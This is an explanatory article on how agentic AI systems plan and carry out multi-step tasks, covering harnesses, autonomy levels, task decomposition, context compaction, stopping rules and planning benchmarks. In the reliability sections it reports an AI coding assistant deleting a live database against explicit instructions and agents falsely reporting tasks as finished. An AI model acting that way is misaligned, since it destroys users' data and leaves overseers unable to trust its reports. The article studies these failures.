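# Agentic AI systems: how they plan and carry out multi-step tasks, and how reliable and consistent they are

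## What is an agentic AI system?

An agentic AI system, or AI agent, is a language model that works in a loop with software that can act on its output. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives, so by itself it can only produce text. In an agent, the model writes an action, such as a web search or a change to a file, and the software carries it out and passes the result back as text. The model then writes the next action, and so on until it produces a reply that ends the task. Programmers use agents to write and repair code, and office workers use them to sort email, book appointments and compile reports.

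Much of the interest in agents, and much of the worry about them, comes from what they can do without supervision. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent can delete a file by mistake and may then base later steps on that error. How useful agents are for long or open-ended work therefore depends on how well they plan, how accurately they carry out the plan, whether their reports match what they did, and whether they would succeed again at the same task.

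### The loop, step by step

A user might ask an agent, "Move my Thursday meeting with Priya to the next hour when we are both free, and let Priya know." The model chooses each step based on its context, which is all the text available to it at that point. At the start, the context contains the request, standing instructions from the developer, and descriptions of four tools: one reads calendars, one compares them, one changes events and one sends email. A successful run might go like this.

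| Step | Action the model chooses | Result that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up Thursday's events | Planning meeting with Priya, 10:00 |
| 2 | Find the next hour free in both calendars | Friday, 14:00 |
| 3 | Move the event to Friday, 14:00 | Event updated |
| 4 | Email Priya the new time | Message sent |

After the fourth result, the model replies to the user instead of writing another action, and the loop stops. The full record of the steps in one attempt is called a trajectory.

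To move a calendar event, the model writes a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in the details (which event, what new time). The surrounding software reads that text and runs the matching function, so the model never changes the calendar itself. Engineers call this function calling. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), written for the French data protection authority, the CNIL, explains that the model composes these requests from documentation in its context. Most products now connect models to tools through one common standard, the Model Context Protocol, which came from the AI company Anthropic.

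Nobody fixed the four steps beforehand. If step 2 had found no shared hour that week, the agent could sensibly have searched the following week or asked the user as its third step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, stresses this dependence on results because an agent needs "ground truth" from its surroundings at each step to assess its progress. Developers commonly also add a hard stop, such as a maximum number of steps, because otherwise only the model's own output ends the run.

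For example, if step 3 in the table returned an error and the model went on to step 4 anyway, Priya would get an email saying the meeting had been moved when it hadn't.

### The model and the harness

Everything in an agent apart from the model is called the harness, or scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, lists its parts: the control loop, the isolated environment where tools run, the layer that stores and retrieves notes, the logic for retrying after a failure, and any system for handing work to other agents. The survey uses "agent" only for the model and its prompting. The word more commonly covers both the model and the harness, which is more practical because nobody can run the model without some kind of harness.

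Harness choices that look trivial can matter a good deal. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent to fix problems in real software projects, the model kept making mistakes with file locations after it moved out of the project's top folder, because the tools accepted locations relative to the current folder. The engineers left the model unchanged but made the tool accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped. They also report spending more time on the tools than on the overall instructions. Chen and colleagues find the same pattern across the literature: the harness often limits how long a task an agent can finish, and the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness. They consider it an open problem to measure how much of an agent's performance comes from the model and how much from the harness, so it is safest to treat any benchmark score as a score for both together.

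The harness also handles most of the memory. A long trajectory can exceed the model's context limit, and the harness then has to summarise or drop older steps, which risks losing a detail that matters later. Chen and colleagues complain that researchers conflate the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and whether information survives from one step or session to the next. For example, a model with a very large context may still start each session with no information from earlier ones.

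### Chatbots, workflows and agents

A plain chatbot produces an answer and waits. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, covers systems whose actions cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself" and excludes chatbots that nobody has set up to act autonomously. The same product can fall on either side of this line. People have called ChatGPT a chatbot throughout its history, but according to Darous, it was only a language model at its release in November 2022. It gained web browsing in 2023 and support for the Model Context Protocol in June 2025, which let it connect to a much wider range of outside applications.

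The difference between an agent and a workflow is harder to see from outside, but it matters more for reliability. In a workflow, programmers set the order of the steps and the model fills in the content of each, whereas in an agent the model picks the steps. Anthropic gives the example of a workflow in which a model writes an outline, the program checks it against some criteria, and the model then writes the document. The meeting request could also run as a workflow, with the same steps in the same order every time: look up, compare, move, email. This would be cheap to run and predictable, but it would fail in any week with no shared free hour unless a programmer had planned for that case.

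Anthropic's guide to building agents advises developers to use the simplest arrangement that works, which might mean no agent at all. Workflows are predictable on well-defined tasks. Agents suit problems where the number of steps can't be known in advance, but they cost more and their errors can compound. The advice is sound because some of the unreliability of agents comes from letting the model choose the steps, and developers who don't need that flexibility can avoid this source of error.

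### Whose definition?

Anthropic draws on that contrast to define agents as systems in which large language models (LLMs) "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". In practice, it says, they are "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". NIST defines an agent by its components, which are at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The two definitions would mostly cover the same systems.

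According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, "AI agent" has no legal definition in the EU, and the broadly agreed minimum is only that the system takes in information from its environment and acts on it in ways that may affect that environment. Darous points out that this minimum is so broad that it does not require a generative model. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that steers around a chair would meet it.

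Officials also disagree about whether "AI agent" and "agentic AI" mean the same thing. NIST treats them as synonyms. An expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, holds that they are not interchangeable. According to *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, which summarises the group's work, an AI agent is a single system, while "agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue it over a longer period. The Commission calls the relation between the two terms "still evolving". NIST's usage is more useful for studying planning and reliability, because the difficulties arise even when a single model runs in a single loop.

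*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey from Duke University, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree, with no single cutoff, along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Lassiter and Bent see a practical problem with current usage. The literature may use "an agent" for a program that calls one tool, a program that pursues an objective over many steps, and a program that adapts over months, but a test that suits one of them may reveal very little about the others.

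### Autonomy as a matter of degree

People were grading automation long before language models existed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation are a familiar descendant. For AI agents, ARC adopts a five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which sorts agents by what the user still has to do.

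Feng and colleagues keep the model, the tools and the request fixed and change only the user's role. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, operator, the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. At level 2, collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work. At level 3, consultant, the agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise; the user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over. At level 4, approver, the agent stops only to get approval in specified risky situations. At level 5, observer, the user can only watch.

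Feng and colleagues base the scale on the argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act on an intention and which grows with the tools an agent has. For example, an agent that does sums all day without supervision, using only a calculator, has a lot of autonomy but very little agency.

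The level matters for reliability because it determines who can catch a mistake. At level 2 the user reads the plan before the system acts, but at level 5 the system carries out even a bad plan without this review.

### A short history

Programs that plan are much older than language models. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a 1960s robot that many regard as the first autonomous one, and gave it a planning program called STRIPS. STRIPS used a formal description of the world and of each action's preconditions and effects to search for a sequence of actions that led to the goal. Lassiter and Bent recount that this approach struggled because it was very hard to turn the real world into symbols accurately and in time to be useful. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks and others instead built reactive systems, which had no internal model and used only rules that tied situations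 to responses. These systems could handle only situations their designers had foreseen, and many researchers ended up combining the two approaches.

Language models offered a way round the description problem because they work from ordinary language. In October 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a pattern in which the model reasons in writing, takes an action, and reads the outcome before reasoning again. Today's agents use recognisably the same loop. In the spring of 2023 developers built open-source experiments such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI around OpenAI's GPT-4. These generated their own lists of sub-tasks and often got stuck repeating them. By mid-2025 Feng and colleagues could cite commercial products such as OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser, Cognition's coding agent Devin, and Google's Deep Research. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a Codex desktop application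 for directing several coding agents at once.

### What agents can do at the end of 2026

Agents can work on their own for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop. NIST's February 2026 press release, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, mentioned these abilities as familiar background. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026), from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In November, the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that public models are improving fast at the skills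 that AI research needs, and that those skills are getting harder to measure.

That same month, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI had found its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs trained models. These figures are compatible with the September announcement, because "can carry out a task of a few days" describes what sometimes happens, while 46% is a rate over many tasks.

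Models lag further behind on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but a computer can't check the choice of a research direction in the same way.

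### Terms that are easy to confuse

Accuracy is the share of attempts that succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader idea of reliability, borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering: whether an agent does the same thing on a repeat run, withstands small changes in conditions, signals when it is likely to fail, and keeps its failures mild. Two scheduling agents could each succeed on 80 requests out of 100, with one failing on every recurring meeting and nothing else, and the other failing at random. Their accuracy is equal, but a user of the first can learn to handle recurring meetings by hand, while a user of the second has to check everything. Accuracy also doesn't reflect how severe a failure is. The paper cites a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.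 A plain success rate would count that as one failure, the same as a misformatted date.

Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution means carrying them out. An agent that emails Priya before looking for a free hour has planned badly. If it takes the steps in the right order but books 04:00 instead of 14:00, the error is in execution. The outcome may look the same to Priya, but a better plan would not prevent the second error.

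"Consistency" covers two unrelated things. Logical consistency means that an agent's statements don't contradict each other or its plans and actions. An agent is logically inconsistent if it reports that a meeting was moved after the calendar tool returned an error. Run-to-run consistency means getting the same outcome when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. If an agent moves the meeting on one run but leaves it in place on the next, given the same calendars and request, it is inconsistent from run to run, even if its report is truthful both times. Some variation between runs is expected because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Run-to-run consistency is not good in itself, since an agent that fails at a task every time is perfectly consistent and gets the highest score on the measure of repeated outcomes that Rabanser and colleagues use.

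## How does an agent turn an open-ended request into steps?

People usually ask an agent for a result without listing the work it involves. An office manager might give an agent a folder of 49 scanned receipts and a spreadsheet of 50 payments and write, "Reconcile March's receipts against the spreadsheet and flag any duplicate payments. Don't change the spreadsheet." To reconcile them, the agent has to match each payment with the receipt that supports it and account for anything left over. The manager hasn't defined a duplicate or mentioned payments without a receipt, so the agent has to settle those points itself or ask.

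Decomposition means breaking a request into smaller tasks. For the receipts, a reasonable decomposition would be:

1. Open the spreadsheet and list the receipts.
2. Read the supplier, date, amount and invoice number on each receipt.
3. Match each receipt to a payment.
4. Flag as duplicates any two payments to the same supplier for the same amount.
5. List payments without a receipt and receipts without a payment.
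6. Write the report.

Even a plan this short can leave out a subtask or put steps in the wrong order. No step here opens February's payments, so if the firm paid an invoice on 27 February and again on 3 March, the agent would miss the duplicate. If the agent did step 5 before step 3, it would list all 50 payments as having no receipt. Agents differ in whether they write such a plan, when they write it, and how much of it they write at once.

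### Hierarchical task networks

In hierarchical task network planning, which is decades older than language models, a program starts with a compound task, such as "reconcile March", and splits it into simpler tasks. It keeps splitting until only primitive tasks remain, which are actions the machine can carry out directly when the conditions for them hold. The program also adds constraints on the order of the tasks to produce a sequence it can execute. As Prasad, Koller and colleagues point out in *ADaPT* (2023), people supplied the knowledge of how to split each task, for example by writing a library of plans. The program could not plan a task that was missing from the library. A language model can propose steps for almost any task, including one nobody has written a plan for, but nothing guarantees that the machine can carry out those steps or that completing them will complete the task.

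### Choosing one step at a time

The ReAct loop needs no written plan. For the receipts task, the model would open the spreadsheet, list the folder, open the first receipt, look for the matching payment, and continue in the same way.

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes this method. The model chooses action number t from (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), where q is the request, each a is an earlier action and each o is the result of that action. An unexpected result can therefore affect the next action.

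This flexibility takes a lot of computation because every action requires a call to the model and every call includes the history. If each of 50 results adds 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the results total 25,000 tokens. But the model processes more than 600,000 tokens of input over the 50 calls, because every call includes all the earlier results again.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can also get stuck repeating the same action. Otani and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on multi-part questions about Wikipedia articles. The model repeated a tool call with identical details in 45.5% of tasks when it worked one step at a time, but in only 5.9% when it wrote whole plans. They suspect that writing out the rest of the plan pushes the model towards a new strategy, whereas a model choosing only the next action can easily choose the failed one again. Some other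 models almost never repeated a call under either method.

### Writing the whole plan first

A plan-first agent writes out all its actions from the request alone. The harness then runs them without going back to the model after each one. Later steps use placeholders for results that don't exist yet, so step 3 of the receipts plan might read "match the output of step 2 to the output of step 1".

Writing out the plan also shows which steps depend on others. To answer "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?", an agent needs four tool calls: one for Google's headcount, one to find Instagram's parent, one for the parent's headcount, and one to compare the two. The Google lookup doesn't depend on the Instagram lookups, so it can run alongside them, and the longest chain of calls that must run in order is three.

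If the action at step k fails, the harness calls the model again with (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ), and the model writes a new plan for the remaining steps. A step-by-step agent would have the same information at that point, but the plan-first agent uses it only when something triggers a new plan.

Otani and colleagues compared making a whole plan first with working step by step, using four models on questions that take several lookups in a database or in Wikipedia. Accuracy was similar in most settings, but Qwen3 did almost ten points better step by step on the Wikipedia questions, and Gemini 3 Flash did about 15 points better with whole plans on one database set. On another database set, GPT-4.1-mini answered 80.4% of questions correctly with whole plans and 80.6% step by step, but its average input was about 44,000 tokens a question with whole plans and 119,000 step by step. Whole plans saved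 the most input tokens where the agent had 27 tools, because every call includes the descriptions of all the tools.

These questions were well defined, the tools were fairly stable, and only a failed tool call triggered a new plan. With the receipts, that trigger would miss some errors. If the scanning software reads £18 as £78, no error comes back and the plan carries on with the wrong amount. Chen and colleagues similarly find, across the research, that committing to a plan early uses little compute and is easy to inspect as long as the environment stays predictable, and that researchers have moved towards replanning as they have taken on less predictable tasks.

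Current products often mix the two methods. In 2026, Anthropic described a system that builds whole applications. Its planner agent expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification, but leaves out fine technical detail because a mistake there would spread into everything built on it. A second agent, the generator, works out the details as it builds. When the engineers tried the generator without the planner, it started building straight away and produced an application with fewer features.

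### Splitting a subtask only when it proves too hard

An agent often can't tell in advance which steps will be hard. Prasad and colleagues give the example of finding a mug in an unfamiliar house, which could take one look at the counter or a search of every cupboard. Their 2023 method, which they tested mainly on GPT-3.5, splits a task into smaller steps only after an attempt at it has failed.

In one method, an executor, a model working one step at a time, first attempts the whole task and ends by writing "task completed" or "task failed". A planner splits the task only if this attempt fails, usually creating three to five subtasks. It joins them with AND if all must succeed in order, or with OR if any one will do. The executor then attempts the subtasks, and the planner splits any that fail, down to a fixed depth. In a simulated household, this method's success rate was 28 percentage points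 higher than that of either a pure step-by-step agent or a fixed plan.

With the receipts, the executor might match 43 but fail on six that it can't read. The planner would then make new steps only for those six, with two alternatives: enlarge the scan and read it again, or find the original in the email archive.

This method splits a task only after an attempt at it fails, so an easy task needs no planning calls. With five subtasks per split and two levels of splitting, the worst case is 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 attempts and six planning calls, and each attempt can involve many calls of its own. In practice, Prasad and colleagues found that the method used about as many calls as methods that simply retry the whole task.

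The weak point is that the executor judges its own work. If it writes "task completed" after skipping the six unreadable receipts, the planner never runs. Prasad and colleagues found that the executor's judgments closely matched the true outcomes in the games they used, but they acknowledge other research that casts doubt on models' ability to judge their own work.

How finely an agent needs to split a task also depends on the model, and a newer model may be able to handle larger subtasks. Anthropic first had its application builder work on one feature at a time, in rounds called sprints. After moving to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineers removed the sprints, and the builder still worked coherently for more than two hours.

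### Handing parts to subagents

A lead agent can also give subtasks to other agents, called subagents, each with its own context. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how the Research feature of its Claude models did this in 2025. The lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context. It then creates subagents, typically three to five at once, which search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent combines the findings and either creates more subagents or ends the research. A separate agent adds the citations.

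The subagents receive only what the lead agent passes on, so their work depends heavily on its instructions. In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

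The format matters because the lead agent has to merge the subagents' results. Suppose it gives 25 receipts to one subagent and 24 to another, and one records totals with tax while the other records them without. Each table looks fine alone, but half the amounts in the merged table don't match the spreadsheet. The subagents can also miss duplicates, because if the two receipts for the same invoice go to different subagents, neither sees both. The lead agent should therefore delegate only the reading of the receipts and search for duplicates itself after the merge.

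In Anthropic's design, the lead agent can't correct a misunderstanding halfway through, because it waits for a whole batch of subagents to finish and can't redirect them in the meantime. The subagents also can't coordinate with each other. Anthropic considers this design a poor fit for work, such as most coding, where all the agents need the same context or their parts depend heavily on one another.

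Running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, but it also uses more tokens. According to Anthropic, agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and systems with several agents use about 15 times as many as a chat. Early versions of the lead agent sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, so its instructions now specify how many agents and tool calls to use: one agent with three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents only for complex research.

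### Task lists, notes and files

Long tasks eventually outgrow the agent's context. *MEMENTO* (2026), a paper on context management, notes that a larger context only postpones this, because the history keeps growing and models use long inputs less well. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), an agent's working state is its context and the files it is working on. Information that drops out of the context is therefore lost unless it is also in a file.

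Long-running agents therefore write a lot down. A page from the conference organiser AI Engineer describes a design that Anthropic published in November 2025. An initial agent turns a broad request, such as "build a Slack clone", into a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. It also sets up a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which keeps earlier versions of the files. For the receipts, the agent could keep a file with 49 lines, each giving one receipt's details and status (unread, matched or unclear). If the agent stopped after receipt 30, a new one could read the file and start at 31.

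The basic technique is simple. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani thinks a developer could build a working version in an evening with a short script and one file, and that Google and Anthropic have put most of their effort into making it recoverable and secure at scale. He also observes that Anthropic has been the most public about its engineering, which is why its products appear so often in accounts of how agents work.

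An agent may need to save more than its plan. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tested how long a plan keeps affecting a model after the model writes it. They took recorded runs in a simulated household, kept the actions and results the same, and compared the model's internal activity with and without the plan in its context. In the larger of two Llama 3.1 models, the difference was about a quarter as large at the second action after the plan as at the first. This supports their advice to preserve the wider state of the task, including what the agent has done and found, as well as the original plan. It doesn't prove that the plan had stopped mattering, because the recorded actions already reflected it, and the models date from 2024.

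### Summaries that replace old context

When the context gets too long, most harnesses use compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the agent pauses, a model summarizes the history, and the agent continues with the summary in place of the history. Harnesses tend to do this well before the context is full, because performance drops before that point. In a variant called context folding, the agent keeps its most recent steps in full alongside its notes.

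Compaction requires an extra model call and a pause, but makes every later call cheaper. The bigger problem is that the summary can leave out something important. Suppose the harness compacts the context after receipt 30, and the summary records all the matches but drops the instruction "Don't change the spreadsheet". A few steps later, the agent corrects a supplier's name in the spreadsheet to make matching easier.

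Requirements of this kind are the most likely to be lost when an agent's context is compacted into a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before compaction. The summaries kept around 81% of them, but dropped instructions about how to work or what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover a lost description from the half-finished product, but nothing in a partly completed reconciliation would show that the spreadsheet was off limits.

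*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that in natural coding sessions, no summariser it tested kept more than 28.6% of what it calls "side constraints", a class of user instructions that compaction often loses. This is much lower than the 81%, but that figure covers all the constraints users gave, so the two don't directly conflict. Instructions were more likely to be kept if users repeated them or phrased them strictly. It was more dependable to have a small separate model read each user message and keep a list of constraints outside the summary. The agent may still disobey a constraint that remains in its context.

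Anthropic has also used a more drastic method, the context reset, in which the harness clears the context and starts a fresh agent with a handoff file. The engineers introduced resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its apparent context limit, and compaction didn't fix this. A reset takes extra time and tokens, and the new agent has only the information in the handoff file. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't wrap up early, so the engineers went back to compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to argue that harnesses are built on assumptions about what a model can't do, and that developers need to keep checking these assumptions because they go out of date as models improve.

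### Replanning after a surprise

At step 4 of the receipts plan, the agent finds two payments of £240 to Harlow Print, on 6 and 20 March, that meet the plan's definition of a duplicate. But the receipts show different invoice numbers, 1180 and 1207, so the firm paid for two separate orders. The definition is wrong, and the agent may have used it to misclassify payments to other suppliers too. A good revision of the plan corrects the definition and applies it to every payment, including those the agent has already checked.

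| Step | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Flag payments with the same supplier and amount | Flag payments whose receipts share an invoice number |
| 4b | (none) | Recheck all earlier payments under the new rule |
| 5 | List payments without a receipt | List them, and compare them by amount and date, as they have no invoice number |

The recheck clears Harlow Print and finds a real duplicate. The spreadsheet shows payments of £312 to both "Northgate Hotel" and "NG Hospitality Ltd", and both receipts are for invoice 2291. The old rule missed this pair because the names differ, and an agent that made an exception only for Harlow Print would have missed it too.

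No tool returned an error here, so a harness that replans only after failed calls would have flagged Harlow Print and moved on. Calling the model after every result could catch the conflict, but it requires more calls. Checkpoints are a compromise. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent reviews each batch of findings and can change its strategy before creating more subagents.

How much work a revision takes also depends on the agent's notes. If it saved the invoice numbers in a file, it can recheck all the payments with little work, but if it kept only "matched" or "not matched", it has to read 49 receipts again.

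### Deciding that the work is finished

In the simplest loop, the agent stops when the model writes a reply instead of an action. Some harnesses instead stop when the model calls a special "done" tool or writes an agreed marker. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) distinguishes premature termination, where an agent stops before it has met the task's conditions, from termination miss, where it keeps working after giving its final answer. Premature termination is more serious because the user may take unfinished work for finished, whereas termination miss mostly wastes calls.

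An agent could easily stop too early, after matching all 49 receipts. "All receipts reconciled" would be true, but one payment, an £18 taxi fare, has no receipt, and the agent hasn't yet looked for duplicates.

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, describe a case from a test of telephone support. The task required an internet speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5, called the "done" tool anyway, and the harness stopped.

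The researchers also asked agents to label their messages to customers with the current stage of the task, then compared the labels with the true stage. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time once a task was complete, but less than 12% of the time in the middle. Most of the wrong labels named a stage the agent had already passed. The newer GPT-6 Astra, after the researchers allowed for its formatting, was right every time in the middle but only 48% of the time at the end, when it labeled finished work as unfinished. This error is safer than labeling unfinished work as finished, though it could still lead to wasted steps.

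In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no closer to being done. The experiment can't show which of the two changes mattered more. But lead agents assign unfinished steps to subagents all the time, so they should check that each part has come back before they report success.

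A more reliable rule takes the decision to stop away from the model that did the work. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), the agent has to submit a certificate listing its evidence. A fixed program compares the certificate with the task's requirements and a protected record of what the tools returned, and the agent may stop only if the evidence is sufficient. Somebody has to write the requirements in a form that a program can check.

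Anthropic's application builder used another agent for this job. Before each sprint, the generator and an evaluator agreed on written criteria for finished work, and one sprint had 27 of them. The evaluator then clicked through the running application and sent back anything that failed. Early evaluators sometimes approved work after finding real faults in it, so an engineer refined their instructions over several rounds. For one test application, the full system of planner, generator and evaluator cost over 20 times as much as a single agent. The single agent's version looked finished, but its central feature didn't work. A later, simpler version of the system took about four hours and $124 to build a music program, and its evaluator still caught missing features.

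The receipts need much less than that. The agent could write down its conditions for stopping at the start and update them when the plan changes:

- Each of the 49 receipts matches exactly one payment, and one payment has no receipt, which accounts for all 50.
- The report flags every invoice number that appears on more than one receipt.
- Each flagged item gives the spreadsheet row and the receipt file.
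- The spreadsheet is identical to a copy saved at the start.

Ordinary code can test all four stopping conditions without another model call. They pass, and the manager receives a report listing one duplicate (the hotel invoice) and one missing receipt (for the taxi fare). If the firm also paid an invoice in both February and March, that duplicate won't appear in the report, because the plan left out February and the stopping conditions came from the same plan.

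## Can language models make correct plans?

Plans for office work are hard to check for correctness because people rarely write down every requirement a plan has to meet. Researchers who want a clear answer therefore use puzzles with complete rules, where a program can check a plan one action at a time.

### What makes a plan valid

A planning problem has a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action aₜ has preconditions, which must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, which turn the state sₜ₋₁ into sₜ. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold in the state before it and the final state meets the goal (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*).

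The most common test is Blocksworld, which has lettered blocks on a table and four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Under the rules given in *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), only one block can be held at a time, and a block can't be lifted if another is on top of it. For example, a problem might start with block C on block A and block B alone on the table, with the goal of building a tower that has A on B and B on C.

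| Step | Valid plan | Invalid plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Unstack C from A |
| 2 | Put C down | Put C down |
| 3 | Pick up B | Pick up A |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Stack A on B |
| 5 | Pick up A | Pick up B |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Stack B on C |

The invalid plan fails at step 5 because A is on B. It has the same six actions as the valid plan and looks equally sensible at a glance, but it completes half of the goal in a way that blocks the other half. If the plan stopped after step 4, every action would be possible, but it would still be invalid because B would not be on C.

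Researchers usually write such problems in a formal language called PDDL, and a program called VAL can then check any plan. Most of the tests below accept any valid plan, even if a shorter one exists.

### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

In 2022, most evidence that language models could plan came from common-sense tasks. Valmeekam (2022) objected in *PlanBench* that such tasks can't separate planning from recall, since a model may reproduce what people usually do. PlanBench instead uses problems like those in the International Planning Competition, a contest for specialised planning programs.

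Its standard Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks. A second set, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same problems with the actions and relations renamed. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a model's attempt at one of these, in which "craves" means "is on top of" and "feast" means "unstack". The renaming leaves the structure of each problem unchanged, so it makes no difference to a conventional planning program.

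Renaming made the language models of early 2024 perform much worse. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, reported that without a worked example, Claude 3 Opus, the best of six models, solved 59.3% of the ordinary problems and GPT-4 solved about 35%. Of the 600 renamed problems, Claude 3 Opus solved none and GPT-4 solved one, or 26 when its instructions included an example. The researchers concluded that the models were probably retrieving something close to plans in their training text, since a system that worked plans out from the rules would not depend so heavily on the names.

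The first reasoning models, which write long intermediate text before they answer, arrived in September 2024. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) also tested random names, in case misleading words such as "feast" had caused the gap. An early version, o1-preview, solved 37.3% of the problems with random names, which suggests that performance fell mainly because the familiar names were missing. A conventional planner, Fast Downward, solved every problem in about a quarter of a second, while o1-preview took almost two minutes on average.

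Renaming also has a gradual effect. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the Blocksworld vocabulary and found that a model's success fell from 67.5% with the usual names to 40.0% when all of them were replaced. The model produced more malformed and impossible actions but never declined to answer.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

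In June 2025 a team at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could adjust. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used Blocksworld and three others:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
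- **Checker Jumping:** swap the red and blue checkers on a line that has one empty space. With n checkers of each colour, the shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n talent agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then dropped to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on solved nearly every Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves), but the models failed at around eight disks (255 moves). Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on the smallest ones the same models did as well or better without it. Near the size at which they failed, the models wrote less reasoning text, although they were well within their length limits. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving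 capabilities for planning tasks".

The number of moves did not predict difficulty across puzzles. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, but the models typically made an illegal move by the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has fewer worked examples of River Crossing, so the models may have seen less of it in training.

### The replies to Apple

Critics answered within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Under the rules, a boat for three people can't get six or more pairs across, but the test still counted failures on those puzzles as errors. The objection is correct, and Apple's researchers removed those puzzles in their revised paper. They argue that their main finding still holds because the models had already failed at three pairs.

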